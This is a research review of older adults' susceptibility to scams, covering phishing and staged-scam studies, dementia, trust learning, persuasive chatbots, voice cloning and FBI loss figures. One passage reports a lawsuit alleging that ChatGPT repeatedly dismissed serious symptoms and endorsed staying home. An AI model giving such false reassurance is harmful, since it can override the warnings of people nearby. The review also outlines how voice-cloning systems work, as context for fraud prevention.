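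Across both age groups, 43% of participants clicked at least once and 12% clicked more than once. Older women were the most susceptible, but there were only about 25 of them. *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, a fuller account of the experiment, reports that younger users became less susceptible over the three weeks and older users did not. Older users may have learned less from repeated exposure, which would fit with weaker episodic memory, but the only feedback anyone received was a harmless web page. When Oliveira and colleagues later showed participants a similar set of emails, the older group rated themselves less likely to click than the younger group did (2.0 against 2.3 on a five-point scale). A safeguard that people must switch on when they feel vulnerable would miss many of those who need it.

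Scammers also seem to adjust their topics to age. Oliveira, Lin and colleagues collected 18,605 emails from the spam folders of 67 younger and older adults and analysed 961 of them in detail. Ebner and colleagues report that older adults received more spam about health and independence, while younger adults received more about leisure and work. Some of the apparent age difference in susceptibility outside the laboratory may therefore reflect differences in what people receive.

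### A staged government scam

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* describes an entire scam that researchers staged in late 2021. Unlike email experiments, it included a live caller. The participants were 644 members of a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area, with an average age of 85.6. The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force", which contacted people by post, email and telephone about suspicious activity on a file needed for their Social Security and Medicare benefits. A live agent tried to ring each person twice, and people could also call a freephone number.

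Most people never spoke to the agent. Of the 203 who did, 97 were sceptical: they questioned the caller or refused to cooperate. The other 106 went along with the call or gave information without objecting. They made up 16.4% of the whole sample, but the better measure of susceptibility is their share of those who had a conversation, which was 52%. About 12% of the sample gave personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The true rate of susceptibility could be higher, because the agent used none of the pressure that real scammers use, or lower when people stand to lose money, because confirming an address is a much smaller step than handing over $9,000.

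Twelve of the 17 people who rang the number themselves complied, compared with 94 of the 186 who answered an incoming call. The group of 17 is small, but the difference suggests that people who place the call themselves, as victims of tech-support scams do, may be among the most trusting.

The sceptical and compliant groups had almost the same average age (85.8 and 86.2). They did not differ detectably in loneliness or general trust either. The compliant group knew less about scams and scored about seven percentage points lower on a test of financial knowledge. Dementia had a more complicated effect, which shows up in the counts behind the percentages:

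| | No conversation | Sceptical | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dementia | 63 | 4 | 15 | 82 |
| Without dementia | 378 | 93 | 91 | 562 |
| Total | 441 | 97 | 106 | 644 |

People with dementia were less likely than the others to speak to the agent (23% against 33%), but those who did were much more likely to comply (79% against 49%). The two differences almost cancelled out, so about 18% of people with dementia and 16% of the others complied overall. The 79% is a rough figure because only 19 people with dementia spoke to the agent. Of the 106 people who complied, 91 did not have dementia, and a safeguard reserved for people with a diagnosis would have missed them.

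### Low scam awareness as an early sign of dementia

Poor scam detection may also appear before a dementia diagnosis. In 2019, Patricia Boyle and other researchers at Rush University in Chicago published a study of 935 older adults without dementia at the start. Participants rated their agreement with five statements on a seven-point scale. The statements, listed by the Penn Memory Center, include one about answering the phone without knowing who is calling, one about finding it hard to end a call from a telemarketer, and "If something sounds too good to be true, it usually is." Higher scores meant lower scam awareness, and the average was 2.8.

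Over about six years, 151 participants developed Alzheimer's dementia and 255 developed mild cognitive impairment (Lincoln Daily News, 2019). *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (Ji and Shroff, 2019) reports that each additional point on the scale was associated with a 56% higher risk of dementia (95% confidence interval 21% to 101%). The risk of mild cognitive impairment was 47% higher, and both associations remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' cognitive scores at the start (HealthDay, 2019). Autopsies of 264 participants found more Alzheimer's-related changes in the brains of those with low scam awareness (Rush University, *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia*).

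Boyle, Wang and colleagues (*Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, 2025) followed 1,092 older adults for an average of five years, during which 188 developed Alzheimer's dementia. They estimated that the dementia began at an average age of 90.9 in people with high scam susceptibility and 98.2 in people with low susceptibility.

These results are good evidence that changes in the brain can affect how people deal with strangers before memory visibly fails, but weaker evidence about fraud itself. Jason Karlawish, a physician at Penn, pointed out in an editorial that the 2019 study doesn't show whether people with low awareness were scammed. Some people may answer every call out of politeness, or because their daughter calls from work.

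The questionnaire would also make a poor diagnostic test. Suppose 16% of a group like the one in 2019 develop dementia within six years, and the half with low awareness run twice the risk of the other half. Their risk is then about 21%, compared with 11% for the others, so nearly four in five people with low awareness do not develop dementia in that time. Karlawish has imagined using real-time financial data to monitor brain health as well as to catch criminals. A bank or chatbot that monitored brain health using evidence of this strength would wrongly alarm far more people than it correctly identified.

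### People who notice decline before tests do

People with subjective cognitive decline feel that their memory or thinking is getting worse, but their scores on standard tests stay normal. Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues (2026), in *Practical judgment in aging*, compared 33 such people with 30 who had no cognitive problems and 30 with mild cognitive impairment, all aged 60 to 90. Participants said what they would do in 15 everyday situations involving safety, medicine, money and other people, and trained raters gave each participant's answers a total score out of 45. A relative, friend or carer separately rated the participant's judgement and vulnerability to exploitation.

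The unimpaired group averaged 37.3 on the judgement test, the group with subjective decline 35.6 and the group with mild cognitive impairment 34.4. Only the difference between the unimpaired group and the group with mild cognitive impairment was statistically significant. The relatives and friends, however, rated people with subjective decline as having worse judgement than unimpaired people and as more vulnerable to exploitation (7.1 against 3.3, where higher is worse). The groups did not differ in their own answers to a scam questionnaire. People with better judgement even described themselves as slightly more susceptible, which is another reason not to rely on self-assessment.

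People with worse judgement were also more likely to have fallen for a scam, or nearly done so, since the start of the pandemic. The correlation was much stronger for judgement as rated by relatives and friends (0.49) than for the test (0.28). But the same relative or friend both rated the person's judgement and reported the scam, and someone who knows that their mother was scammed will probably think less of her judgement. The test result is therefore more trustworthy, even though the correlation is weaker.

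Sergeyev and colleagues suggest that vulnerability may follow an inverted U as cognition declines. People with subtle decline still answer the phone and manage their own money, while people with advanced dementia have less contact with scammers and less control over payments. This is a hypothesis, and their data can't settle it because they included nobody with dementia. Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021) offer some support in *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*. Among people with cognitive decline in Japan, they found that those with better cognition were more vulnerable. In the staged scam in Chicago, people with dementia had fewer conversations with the caller, which fits the hypothesis, but they complied so often in those conversations that their overall risk was no lower.

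### Brain scans of people who were defrauded

Brain imaging suggests a possible reason some people don't sense that anything is wrong. In studies that Ebner and colleagues review, older adults who had been financially exploited had less volume in the insula than those who had avoided exploitation. This region combines bodily signals, such as a racing heart, with information from outside the body. The exploited group also had less volume in part of the temporal lobe involved in social reasoning. Their default mode network, a set of regions that contributes to memory and to forming impressions of people, had less coordinated activity and stronger links to another network. Separately, older adults showed less activity in the insula than younger adults when they saw cues of untrustworthiness.

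If the insula contributes to the gut feeling that something is off, a person whose insula responds weakly might understand a scammer's story but never feel alarmed. But the researchers scanned the victims after the fraud, so the brain differences might have come from the stress of the loss or from early disease that also affected other abilities. A related study found that, at greater ages, older adults who were better at reading their own bodily signals were also better at detecting lies and phishing emails. In an imaging study of judgement, Sergeyev and colleagues found that more intact white matter in one tract went with worse judgement as rated by relatives and friends, the opposite of what they had predicted.

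### What a safeguard can take over

The evidence that working memory is the weak point is weaker than the evidence that older adults do worse in covert tests. But reducing the load on working memory is easy and would probably help anyone on a stressful call. An assistant that listens with the user's consent could list what the caller has claimed and show the earlier version when the story changes. It could look up an agency's official number, so the person doesn't have to rely on one the caller supplied. It could also remember that someone rang last week with the same request.

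A warning like "Courts don't collect bail at the door. Hang up and ring your granddaughter" is better than a list of ten warning signs to remember, because it gives one instruction and draws on knowledge, which tends to last. The system should give the warning without waiting for the person to ask. In Gavett and colleagues' laboratory study, nearly all the participants who were suspicious logged in anyway, so a warning probably needs to appear at the moment of payment or login, with an easy way to stop. These are inferences from how people fail, and none of the experiments above tested an assistant of this kind.

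Age by itself is a poor basis for deciding who gets such help. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that performance declined with age on average, but it also varied more among older participants than among younger ones, so some older people did very well. In the Chicago experiment, age didn't separate sceptical people from compliant ones, even though participants ranged from 65 to 105. A protection that switched on at 60 would burden many capable people and leave out younger people who are easily scammed.

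Events on the call are a better trigger for safeguards than the user's age, because a courier coming to collect cash and a stranger who demands secrecy are dangerous to people of any age. People could then choose extra protection for themselves, perhaps after noticing changes in their own memory, hearing about them from a relative or scoring high on the vulnerability scale. That would let them decide, while still well able to, what kind of interruption they would accept later.

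## How older adults decide whom and what to trust

An interruption during a scam call helps only if the person believes it over the caller. The caller usually has the advantage, because the person may already have spent twenty minutes listening to people posing as a sobbing granddaughter and her attorney. Experiments partly support the common explanation that older adults are defrauded because they trust too easily, but they also show older adults being more guarded than younger ones with people they have just met.

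### Faces and pleas for help

In *Neural and behavioral bases of age differences in perceptions of trust* (2012), Castle, Eisenberger and colleagues asked older and younger adults to rate faces. Both groups gave similar ratings to faces with trustworthy cues, but older adults rated faces with untrustworthy cues as more trustworthy and more approachable than younger adults did. *Age-Related Differences in Amygdala Activation Associated With Face Trustworthiness* (2022) also reports an age difference for faces that looked ambiguously untrustworthy.

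The ratings rose only for the untrustworthy-looking faces, which narrowed the gap between the two sets. A general lean towards trust would have raised the ratings of every face, so this looks more like reduced sensitivity to bad signs than a shift in response bias. But the labels describe only how people looked, not how they behaved. A scammer can steal a pleasant profile photograph, and a caller on the phone has no visible face.

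In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, Gunderson and ten Brinke (2021) used real, high-stakes lies. They showed 58 older adults (average age 74) and 61 young adults (average age 19) twelve short videos of people pleading for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted six of the pleaders of murdering that relative. After each video, participants judged whether the pleader was lying and said how much hypothetical money, from $0 to $100, they would give to a fundraiser for the search.

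The older group was no worse at telling liars from honest people. Its average d' was 0.60, compared with 0.40 for the younger group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups leaned towards believing what they were told, but this truth bias was stronger in the older group, whose response bias (c) averaged 0.44, compared with 0.12 in the younger group. At those averages, an older viewer would catch about 44% of the liars and wrongly accuse 23% of the honest pleaders, while a younger viewer would catch 53% and wrongly accuse 37%.

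Despite the difference in bias, the age groups did not detectably differ in how much they offered to donate. Participants offered the murderers about $32 on average and the honest pleaders about $41. People with a stronger truth bias tended to offer the liars more. Because older participants had a stronger bias, a statistical model showed a small indirect path from age to larger donations, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. If the path is real, something else offset it, perhaps social support among the older group or poor financial knowledge among the younger. The experiment is evidence that older adults believe more pleas, but it does not show that they give liars more money.

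Older adults aren't biased towards belief in every setting. In the email experiment by Lee and colleagues, they mistook more legitimate messages for scams than younger adults did. People may have learned to distrust email without becoming warier of a person in distress. A family-emergency scam, with its pleading relative, is much more like the videos than the emails, so a general reminder to be suspicious may be more useful for phone calls than for email.

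### Learning from how a partner behaves

Viewers judge a face or a short video once, but romance-baiting scams go on for weeks, and the target can have second thoughts at any point. In *Age and loneliness relate to reduced trust learning*, Sladky, Riva and Lamm (2026) studied how people revise their trust over repeated dealings. They compared 52 adults aged 64 to 84 with 62 aged 20 to 33, and chose participants in both groups who reported either high or low loneliness.

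Each participant briefly met two partners and then played 20 rounds of an investment game with each. In every round, the participant had ten points, later converted into euros, and invested at least one of them in the partner. The investment tripled, and the partner then sent something back. One partner always returned at least as much as the participant had invested, while the other never returned more than that. A computer program actually determined both partners' responses.

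Older adults began more cautiously, investing an average of 5.2 points in the first round, before either partner had done anything, compared with 6.4 for younger adults. As the game went on, they distinguished less clearly between the good and bad partners than younger adults did, and adjusted their investments less often in response to what a partner had just done. At the end, their trustworthiness ratings for the two partners were closer together than those of younger adults.

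Most of the difference arose because older adults invested less in the good partner than younger adults did. Sladky and colleagues describe older adults as more trusting towards the bad partner, but they found no significant age difference in investments in that partner. In this game, older adults mainly missed out on gains, which is a different problem from being cheated.

The researchers also estimated how quickly each person's beliefs changed. In simplified form, their model is:

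new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (actual return − old expectation)

For example, suppose two people each expect a partner to return 50 points, and the partner returns nothing three times in a row. With a learning rate of 0.3, the expectation falls to about 17 points. With a rate of 0.1, it falls only to about 36. Estimated learning rates were lowest in lonely older adults, with no detectable difference between older and younger adults who weren't lonely. Loneliness might slow this kind of learning, or people who struggle to learn whom to trust might become lonely. The study tested each person only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

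In the model, the age difference in learning also appeared mainly in dealings with the bad partner. That would be worrying for fraud, but the model's estimates are of inferred beliefs, and actual investments in that partner showed no clear age difference. Brain scans during the game may help explain the slow learning. The amygdala, a region involved in learning from rewards and threats, was less active in older adults than in younger adults as they prepared to invest, but more active when they saw the result. Older adults seem to have noticed the result but used it less in their next decision.

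### Too trusting, or slow to revise trust

These two problems can lead to the same loss, but they call for different safeguards. People who believe strangers too readily need help at first contact. Their phone could check an unknown number before putting the call through, or, if a caller claims to be a relative, an assistant could tell them to ring that relative back before discussing money.

People who start out wary but revise their trust slowly will get little from a warning at first contact and need help later, when the evidence has changed. An assistant that tracks a caller's claims could do the same for a new online friend and remind the user before a payment: "He has cancelled three video calls, and this is his second request for money." The reminder would help them revise their trust. Checking again before each payment would also help protect them from repeated demands.

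Telling everyone to trust less could do harm. The older adults in the game already invested too little in the partner who treated them well. A lonely person who turns away trustworthy people may also end up with nobody to consult about an offer. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, having nobody to consult was linked to losses.

Faster learning wouldn't prevent every scam either. The bad partner in the game gave poor returns, so players could learn from experience not to trust them. But a romance-baiting scammer may be kind for weeks, and a fake trading platform can show healthy profits until the victim tries to withdraw them. Someone who learns quickly from that evidence will trust the scammer sooner. An assistant therefore also needs evidence from outside the relationship, such as whether a regulator has heard of the platform.

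### Older adults' use of AI

Older adults would also have to trust such an assistant, and many have already used AI. Robin Brewer, in *Older adults are using AI*, describes a University of Michigan poll of nearly 3,000 Americans over 50, which is a lower age limit than most fraud research uses. In the poll, 55% said they had used AI that they could speak or type to. Half had used a voice assistant in the past year, and a quarter had used a chatbot. A safeguard that works by voice would therefore be familiar to more of them than one that requires typing. But people with better health, more education and higher incomes were more likely to use voice assistants, so such a safeguard could easily miss those with the least other support.

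Among respondents, 54% said they trusted AI-generated content and 46% said they did not. Only half were confident they could tell when it was wrong. These figures can't show whether their trust was well calibrated, because that depends on which systems they used and how often those systems made mistakes. In the MIT AgeLab article *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär notes that researchers still don't know how the tendency to trust AI too much or too little changes with age.

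The article also describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and supported his decision to stay at home, even as people around him urged him to go to hospital. He was later in intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism. Although the allegation concerns medical advice, a chatbot's reassurance about a scam could also outweigh the doubts of people nearby. Scammers try to achieve the same effect by telling victims not to talk to anyone.

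### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to discount bad advice from a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered again.

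The adviser was a chatbot in the first three experiments, and either a chatbot or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how often the chatbot won the fifth argument, by its record in the first four.

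| Experiment | Participants and average age | Saw correct answers? | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students, 22 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Students, 21 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Students, 21 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Students, 21 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | US adults recruited online, 37 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

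The percentages differ between experiments partly because the final questions were different. In the first two experiments, the final question was one participants were unsure how to answer. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone the chatbot persuaded gave up a correct answer.

Participants who saw the correct answers learned to discount the inaccurate chatbot. Without that feedback, its record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 48% of participants to abandon an answer they had been sure of, which was not significantly different from the 38% persuaded by the chatbot with a perfect record. A one-line message stating the wrong answer persuaded fewer than 20% of participants who got no feedback, so most of the chatbot's influence came from the conversation.

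Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment whose chatbot had failed four times still followed it 61% of the time on the final question. Afterwards, they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 and were unsure whether it had made mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. Someone might therefore recognise that a chatbot is unreliable, follow it anyway and never suspect that a criminal is using it to scam them.

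Participants didn't need time to build trust. In the fourth experiment, the chatbot won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. Those advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question, so a practised fraudster would probably do better than they did. Across the experiments, chatbots that opened with flattery were more likely to persuade people, but Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so they can't be sure it was the cause.

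### What carries over from students to older adults

None of the experiments had a separate group of older adults. Older adults probably need feedback too, because people of any age find it hard to learn from errors they never discover. If their slower learning in the investment game also applies to machines, they might adjust even less than students when they do discover an error.

The percentages are less likely to carry over to older adults. Students may begin with more trust in chatbots than people over 50, nearly half of whom say they don't trust AI content. Older adults may also know more about the subjects scammers lie about, and people who were confident in a correct answer were somewhat harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimated that a chatbot would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in a correct answer, and 60% of those who were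 90% confident. Someone who is certain that courts don't send people to collect bail money should be harder to persuade, but might still give in.

The stakes differed too. Participants could change their minds about a physics question without losing anything, while a scam victim has savings to protect and believes a frightened relative needs rescuing. Scam victims usually get feedback only after their money is gone. People who follow bad advice from a fraud assistant might not discover the mistake for weeks, and they might never learn that a caller they hung up on was genuine.

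### Friendly wording and checkable evidence

Many chatbots have a friendly manner, and *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested its effect on 199 participants aged 19 to 78, with an average age of 46. Each participant answered six factual questions while seeing a chatbot's suggested answers, about half of which were wrong. Participants were randomly assigned to see either plain answers or the same answers with emojis, emotional wording and the opening "Amazing question!" All of them could search the web.

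When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with it (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because the effect was not statistically significant when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057). But the two estimates were almost the same size, so warmth may increase agreement whether or not the answer is correct. The experiment detected no effect of warmth on participants' overall accuracy or on how often they checked other sources.

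Participants were free to check answers on ordinary websites, but 63 never opened one during the task, while 82 did so for every question. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues left age out of their statistical models, so their results don't show whether a warm style affects a 75-year-old more or less than a 25-year-old.

In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older Americans, with an average age of 66, illustrated stories about a voice assistant called Robin. In each story, Robin gave an older man living alone a reminder or an emergency alert and then explained the reason. The researchers varied Robin's personality and the evidence in the explanation, which was either something the man had said before or a current sensor reading. In a reminder about the rubbish, the agreeable version included the words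 "I thought a reminder now might be helpful", while the disagreeable one ended with "take it out now".

Participants trusted the agreeable version more and said they would rely on it more, but they did not rate it as more intelligent. Several described the disagreeable version as rude or condescending. The kind of evidence mattered mainly in emergencies, when sensor readings led to higher ratings than past conversations did for trust, reliance, perceived intelligence and other measures. The gain in trust was only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

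These results suggest that a fraud warning should be polite and state a fact about the current call, such as "This number does not belong to the court." Reminding people that they once said they were worried about scams would probably be less convincing. But the emergencies in the stories were hazards such as fires and health incidents, with no caller arguing against the assistant. Participants also rated an assistant in someone else's home and never had to act on its advice. The stories didn't test whether people could recognise a mistaken alert, so higher trust ratings don't show that people were better at judging when to trust the assistant.

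### An adviser that competes with a scammer

Friendliness is an easy way for an AI fraud adviser to gain the trust it needs to interrupt a scam, and rudeness would probably reduce that trust. But a scammer's chatbot can be just as friendly, fluent and patient, including when it plays a romantic partner. People who get used to following advice because the chatbot is pleasant are relying on a quality that scammers can copy.

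None of these experiments tested whether trust in a good assistant spreads to a fraudulent one, so the size of that risk is unknown. Scammers may not need that existing trust, because Jones and colleagues found that people readily followed a chatbot they had never used before. Withholding a friendly assistant from older adults would therefore not protect them from a fraudulent one that seems friendly.

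Trust in the adviser would be safer if it rested on things that are harder to fake. The adviser could appear only in a place the person has chosen beforehand, such as the phone's call screen, and never contact them from an outside number. A caller claiming to be "your bank's AI safety assistant" would then be suspect from the start. The adviser could also recommend checks that don't require trusting it, such as calling the granddaughter or the number on the back of a bank card.

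The adviser could also supply some of the feedback people need. After a warning, it could report what it later learned, including its mistakes: "The call I interrupted on Tuesday was from your pharmacy." If it makes such mistakes often, people should trust its warnings less. The feedback would be incomplete, since the adviser often won't be able to find out who was calling. Older adults may also need to see several outcomes before they change how much they rely on it.

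Because false reassurance can do far more harm than a false alarm, the adviser should be quicker to raise doubts than to declare a caller safe. When it finds nothing wrong, it could state what it has and hasn't checked. If it says nothing, someone used to its warnings may take the silence as a sign that the caller is genuine.

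## What voice cloning changes

Most people take a relative's voice on the phone as proof of who is calling, and voice cloning makes that proof unreliable for listeners of any age. Officials warn prominently about cloned relatives, but family-emergency calls account for less than 1% of the AI-related losses that victims report to the FBI. A good safeguard therefore can't depend on people recognising a voice, and it shouldn't treat cloned relatives as the main threat to their savings.

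### How cloning works

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a typical system as three neural networks in a row. The first, a speaker encoder, reduces a recording of someone's voice to a list of numbers. Engineers train it to judge whether two recordings come from the same person, so it learns to give one person's recordings similar numbers whatever that person is saying. The second network takes those numbers and any typed text, and calculates how strong the sound should be at each frequency over time. The third, a vocoder, converts that pattern into audible speech. A scammer can therefore use a clip of someone describing a holiday to generate a request for bail money in that person's voice.

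The clip can be short because it only has to show which voice to imitate. The other two networks have already learned how people speak from many hours of other people's recordings. Older systems needed far more speech and retraining for each new person, but current ones can work from a few seconds without retraining. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone 220 people's voices from two short recordings each. The real clips in their study averaged about five seconds, so about ten seconds of speech per person was probably enough.

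Scammers often take voice samples from social media videos, according to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026). Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* reports that a US senator questioned four voice cloning companies in April 2026, including on whether they check that the speaker has consented.

Background noise can spoil a clone, and emotion is harder to reproduce than the basic sound of a voice, which matters in a call that depends on sobbing. But crying and a bad line also hide flaws, just as they helped the people who played grandchildren in the Rhode Island scheme. Typing out replies would also slow the conversation, but a scammer can limit the delay by having the "relative" say two sentences before an "attorney" takes over.

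### Recognising a voice and spotting a fake

Barrington and colleagues tested whether people can tell who is speaking and, separately, whether they can tell that a voice is artificial. In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices were artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical (median) listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the other speaker, the figure was 83%. It was only 11% for real recordings of two people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to every pair.

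In the second experiment, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. If a correctly identified clone counts as a hit, these averages give almost no response bias and a d' of about 0.7, which means the listeners had some ability to tell the voices apart. At these rates, a person would accept 39 of every 100 cloned voices and reject 33 of every 100 real ones. The listeners were also concentrating on the task and knew that some voices were fake, advantages a frightened grandparent usually lacks.

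Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. Barrington and colleagues suggest that people could keep a suspicious caller talking and ask open-ended questions. This is risky advice for a family-emergency call, where the supposed relative may say very little and every extra minute gives the other callers more time to apply pressure. Listeners also relied on cues that didn't help. Many mentioned background noise, but the researchers found no significant link between the noise in a clip and how well people judged it.

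These listeners had never met the speakers, whereas a mother knows her daughter's voice well. There is little research on whether that familiarity protects her. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment that cloned the voice of a university professor the participants knew. They correctly identified the cloned voice in only 37% of cases. They probably knew the professor's voice less well than a mother knows her daughter's, but the result gives no reason to think that familiarity is enough.

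People may also be getting more likely to mistake real voices for fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people judge whether clips were real or fake in an online game, and compared the results with the same game's in 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people can hear the signs of synthesis as well as before but have become more suspicious.

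Their figures suggest that discernment fell as well. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more of the fakes, about 80% of them. Instead, d' fell from roughly 1.2 to 0.9, probably because the fakes had improved. For clips from commercial services, players caught just 61.3%, almost the same share as in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues. The comparison between years is imperfect, because the 2026 game used different real recordings, which may have been harder to judge. (A software detector got 94.5% of the 2026 clips right, though such detectors often fail on systems they haven't met before.)

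Practice helped a little. Players saw the right answer after every clip, and accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices without improving their judgements.

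### A test with scam scripts

Unlike those experiments, which used clips unrelated to fraud, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. The researchers wrote four scripts, about a bank, a tax debt, a lottery and a prize, and produced calm and urgent versions of each with human speakers and AI voices. The 22 participants judged all 16 clips and got only 37.5% right, which is worse than guessing. A majority mistook six of the eight AI clips for human speech and five of the eight human clips for AI. Participants were often fairly confident in their wrong answers.

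Bhatti and colleagues report a d' close to zero, but 37.5% accuracy on an even mix of clips implies a d' of about −0.6 or lower. Participants tended to choose the wrong answer, possibly because they took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker. The researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice, and the AI voices may have performed them better than the people did.

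The experiment used two human speakers, two AI voices and 22 listeners, so the 37.5% could easily change in a larger one. The AI voices were stock voices from a text-to-speech service, so participants judged whether a stranger sounded human, not whether a caller was someone they knew. The experiment is a good reason not to treat an "um" or a catch in the voice as a sign of a real person, but it is weak evidence of how often people are fooled.

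### Older listeners

Studies disagree about whether age makes fakes harder to detect. In the 2021 version of the game, which Müller and colleagues reported in 2022, older participants were easier to fool than younger ones. Barrington and colleagues detected no effect of listener age in either of their experiments, and Müller and Choong saw no meaningful trend in 2026. But these later results provide little evidence about people over 60. Barrington and colleagues' listeners were 18 to 77 years old, with an average age of 35 and a standard deviation of 12, so few can have been over 60. Müller and Choong compared ages only up to 49.

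In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, Herrmann and Cui (2025) found that older adults were worse than younger adults at telling which voices were computer-generated. They played sentences from ten human speakers and ten Google text-to-speech voices to 58 people aged 22 to 38 and 60 people aged 54 to 79.

High-frequency hearing loss does not seem to explain why the older group did worse. Hearing loss usually affects high frequencies first, and AI speech has less detail there, so Herrmann and Cui removed everything above 4 kHz for about half the participants. If hearing loss caused the gap, this should have brought the younger group down to the older group's level, but the gap remained. Traditional phone lines also cut out high frequencies, so the gap would probably remain on a call.

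In a second experiment, people who were better at recognising emotions from tone of voice were also better at identifying AI speech, even after the researchers accounted for hearing and experience with voice assistants. This is a correlation, but it suggests that people who miss AI speech have trouble interpreting the rhythm and melody of speech, in which case turning up the volume won't help. The study excluded people who used hearing aids and, like the scam-call study, used stock voices.

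Older adults are probably somewhat worse at noticing that a voice is artificial, but for safeguard design it matters more that much younger listeners also do badly. None of these experiments tested older adults with a clone of someone close to them, so the evidence on that situation comes mainly from victims.

### A kidnapping call in California

Deborah Del Mastro, a victim from Martinez, California, testified on July 29 at the Senate Special Committee on Aging's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). She is 64, according to ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (2026). Del Mastro writes in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026) that a man called on the morning of May 14, said he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Then a crying voice came on and apologised. "IT WAS HER VOICE," she writes. The man said that her daughter had seen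 a drug deal. He demanded $20,000 and threatened to sell her daughter.

He told Del Mastro to bring a charger because she wouldn't see her daughter again if they lost contact, and he kept her on the phone for five and a half hours. She drove from shop to shop to send money to Mexico, and her husband joined her after she locked her keys in the car. Together they made four payments totalling $5,400. About four hours into the call, after the third payment, the daughter's voice came back on the line, saying that she was sorry and loved her mother. Another man then threatened them until they sent the last $1,200. The call ended when the first man said that the daughter was waiting outside a Walmart. Her daughter wasn't there, so Del Mastro rang her, and she answered from work.

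ConsumerAffairs describes the voice as an AI-generated imitation, and the committee listed Del Mastro as the victim of an AI-enabled scam. Her statement contains no recording or technical analysis, however, and a frightened parent could also mistake an actor's sobs for her daughter's. If the voice was cloned, it only had to say a few words at a time, and short clips are the hardest to judge. The voice also returned just before a new demand for money, when the couple might have started to have doubts. Cloning makes it easy to renew a victim's belief in this way. But most of the call consisted of threats, errands and enforced silence, which don't require AI.

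### What victims report to the FBI

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that this was the first such total in the FBI's annual report, so there is no trend to examine yet. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of these complaints but reported 39% of the losses, about $352 million. The table shows some of the main types of complaint for all ages, with averages calculated from the FBI's totals.

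| AI-related complaints in 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,000 |
| Tech support | 574 | $19 million | $34,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19 million | $30,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7 million | $27,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $3 million | $1,700 |
| All types | 22,364 | $893 million | $40,000 |

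The FBI calls family-emergency scams "distress scams" and counts them under confidence and romance. It puts losses to them at just over $5 million, but doesn't make clear whether that figure covers all distress scams or only calls with suspected cloning. If it covers all of them, the losses that involved cloning are smaller. The call centres in the Dominican Republic took about as much using people to play the grandchildren.

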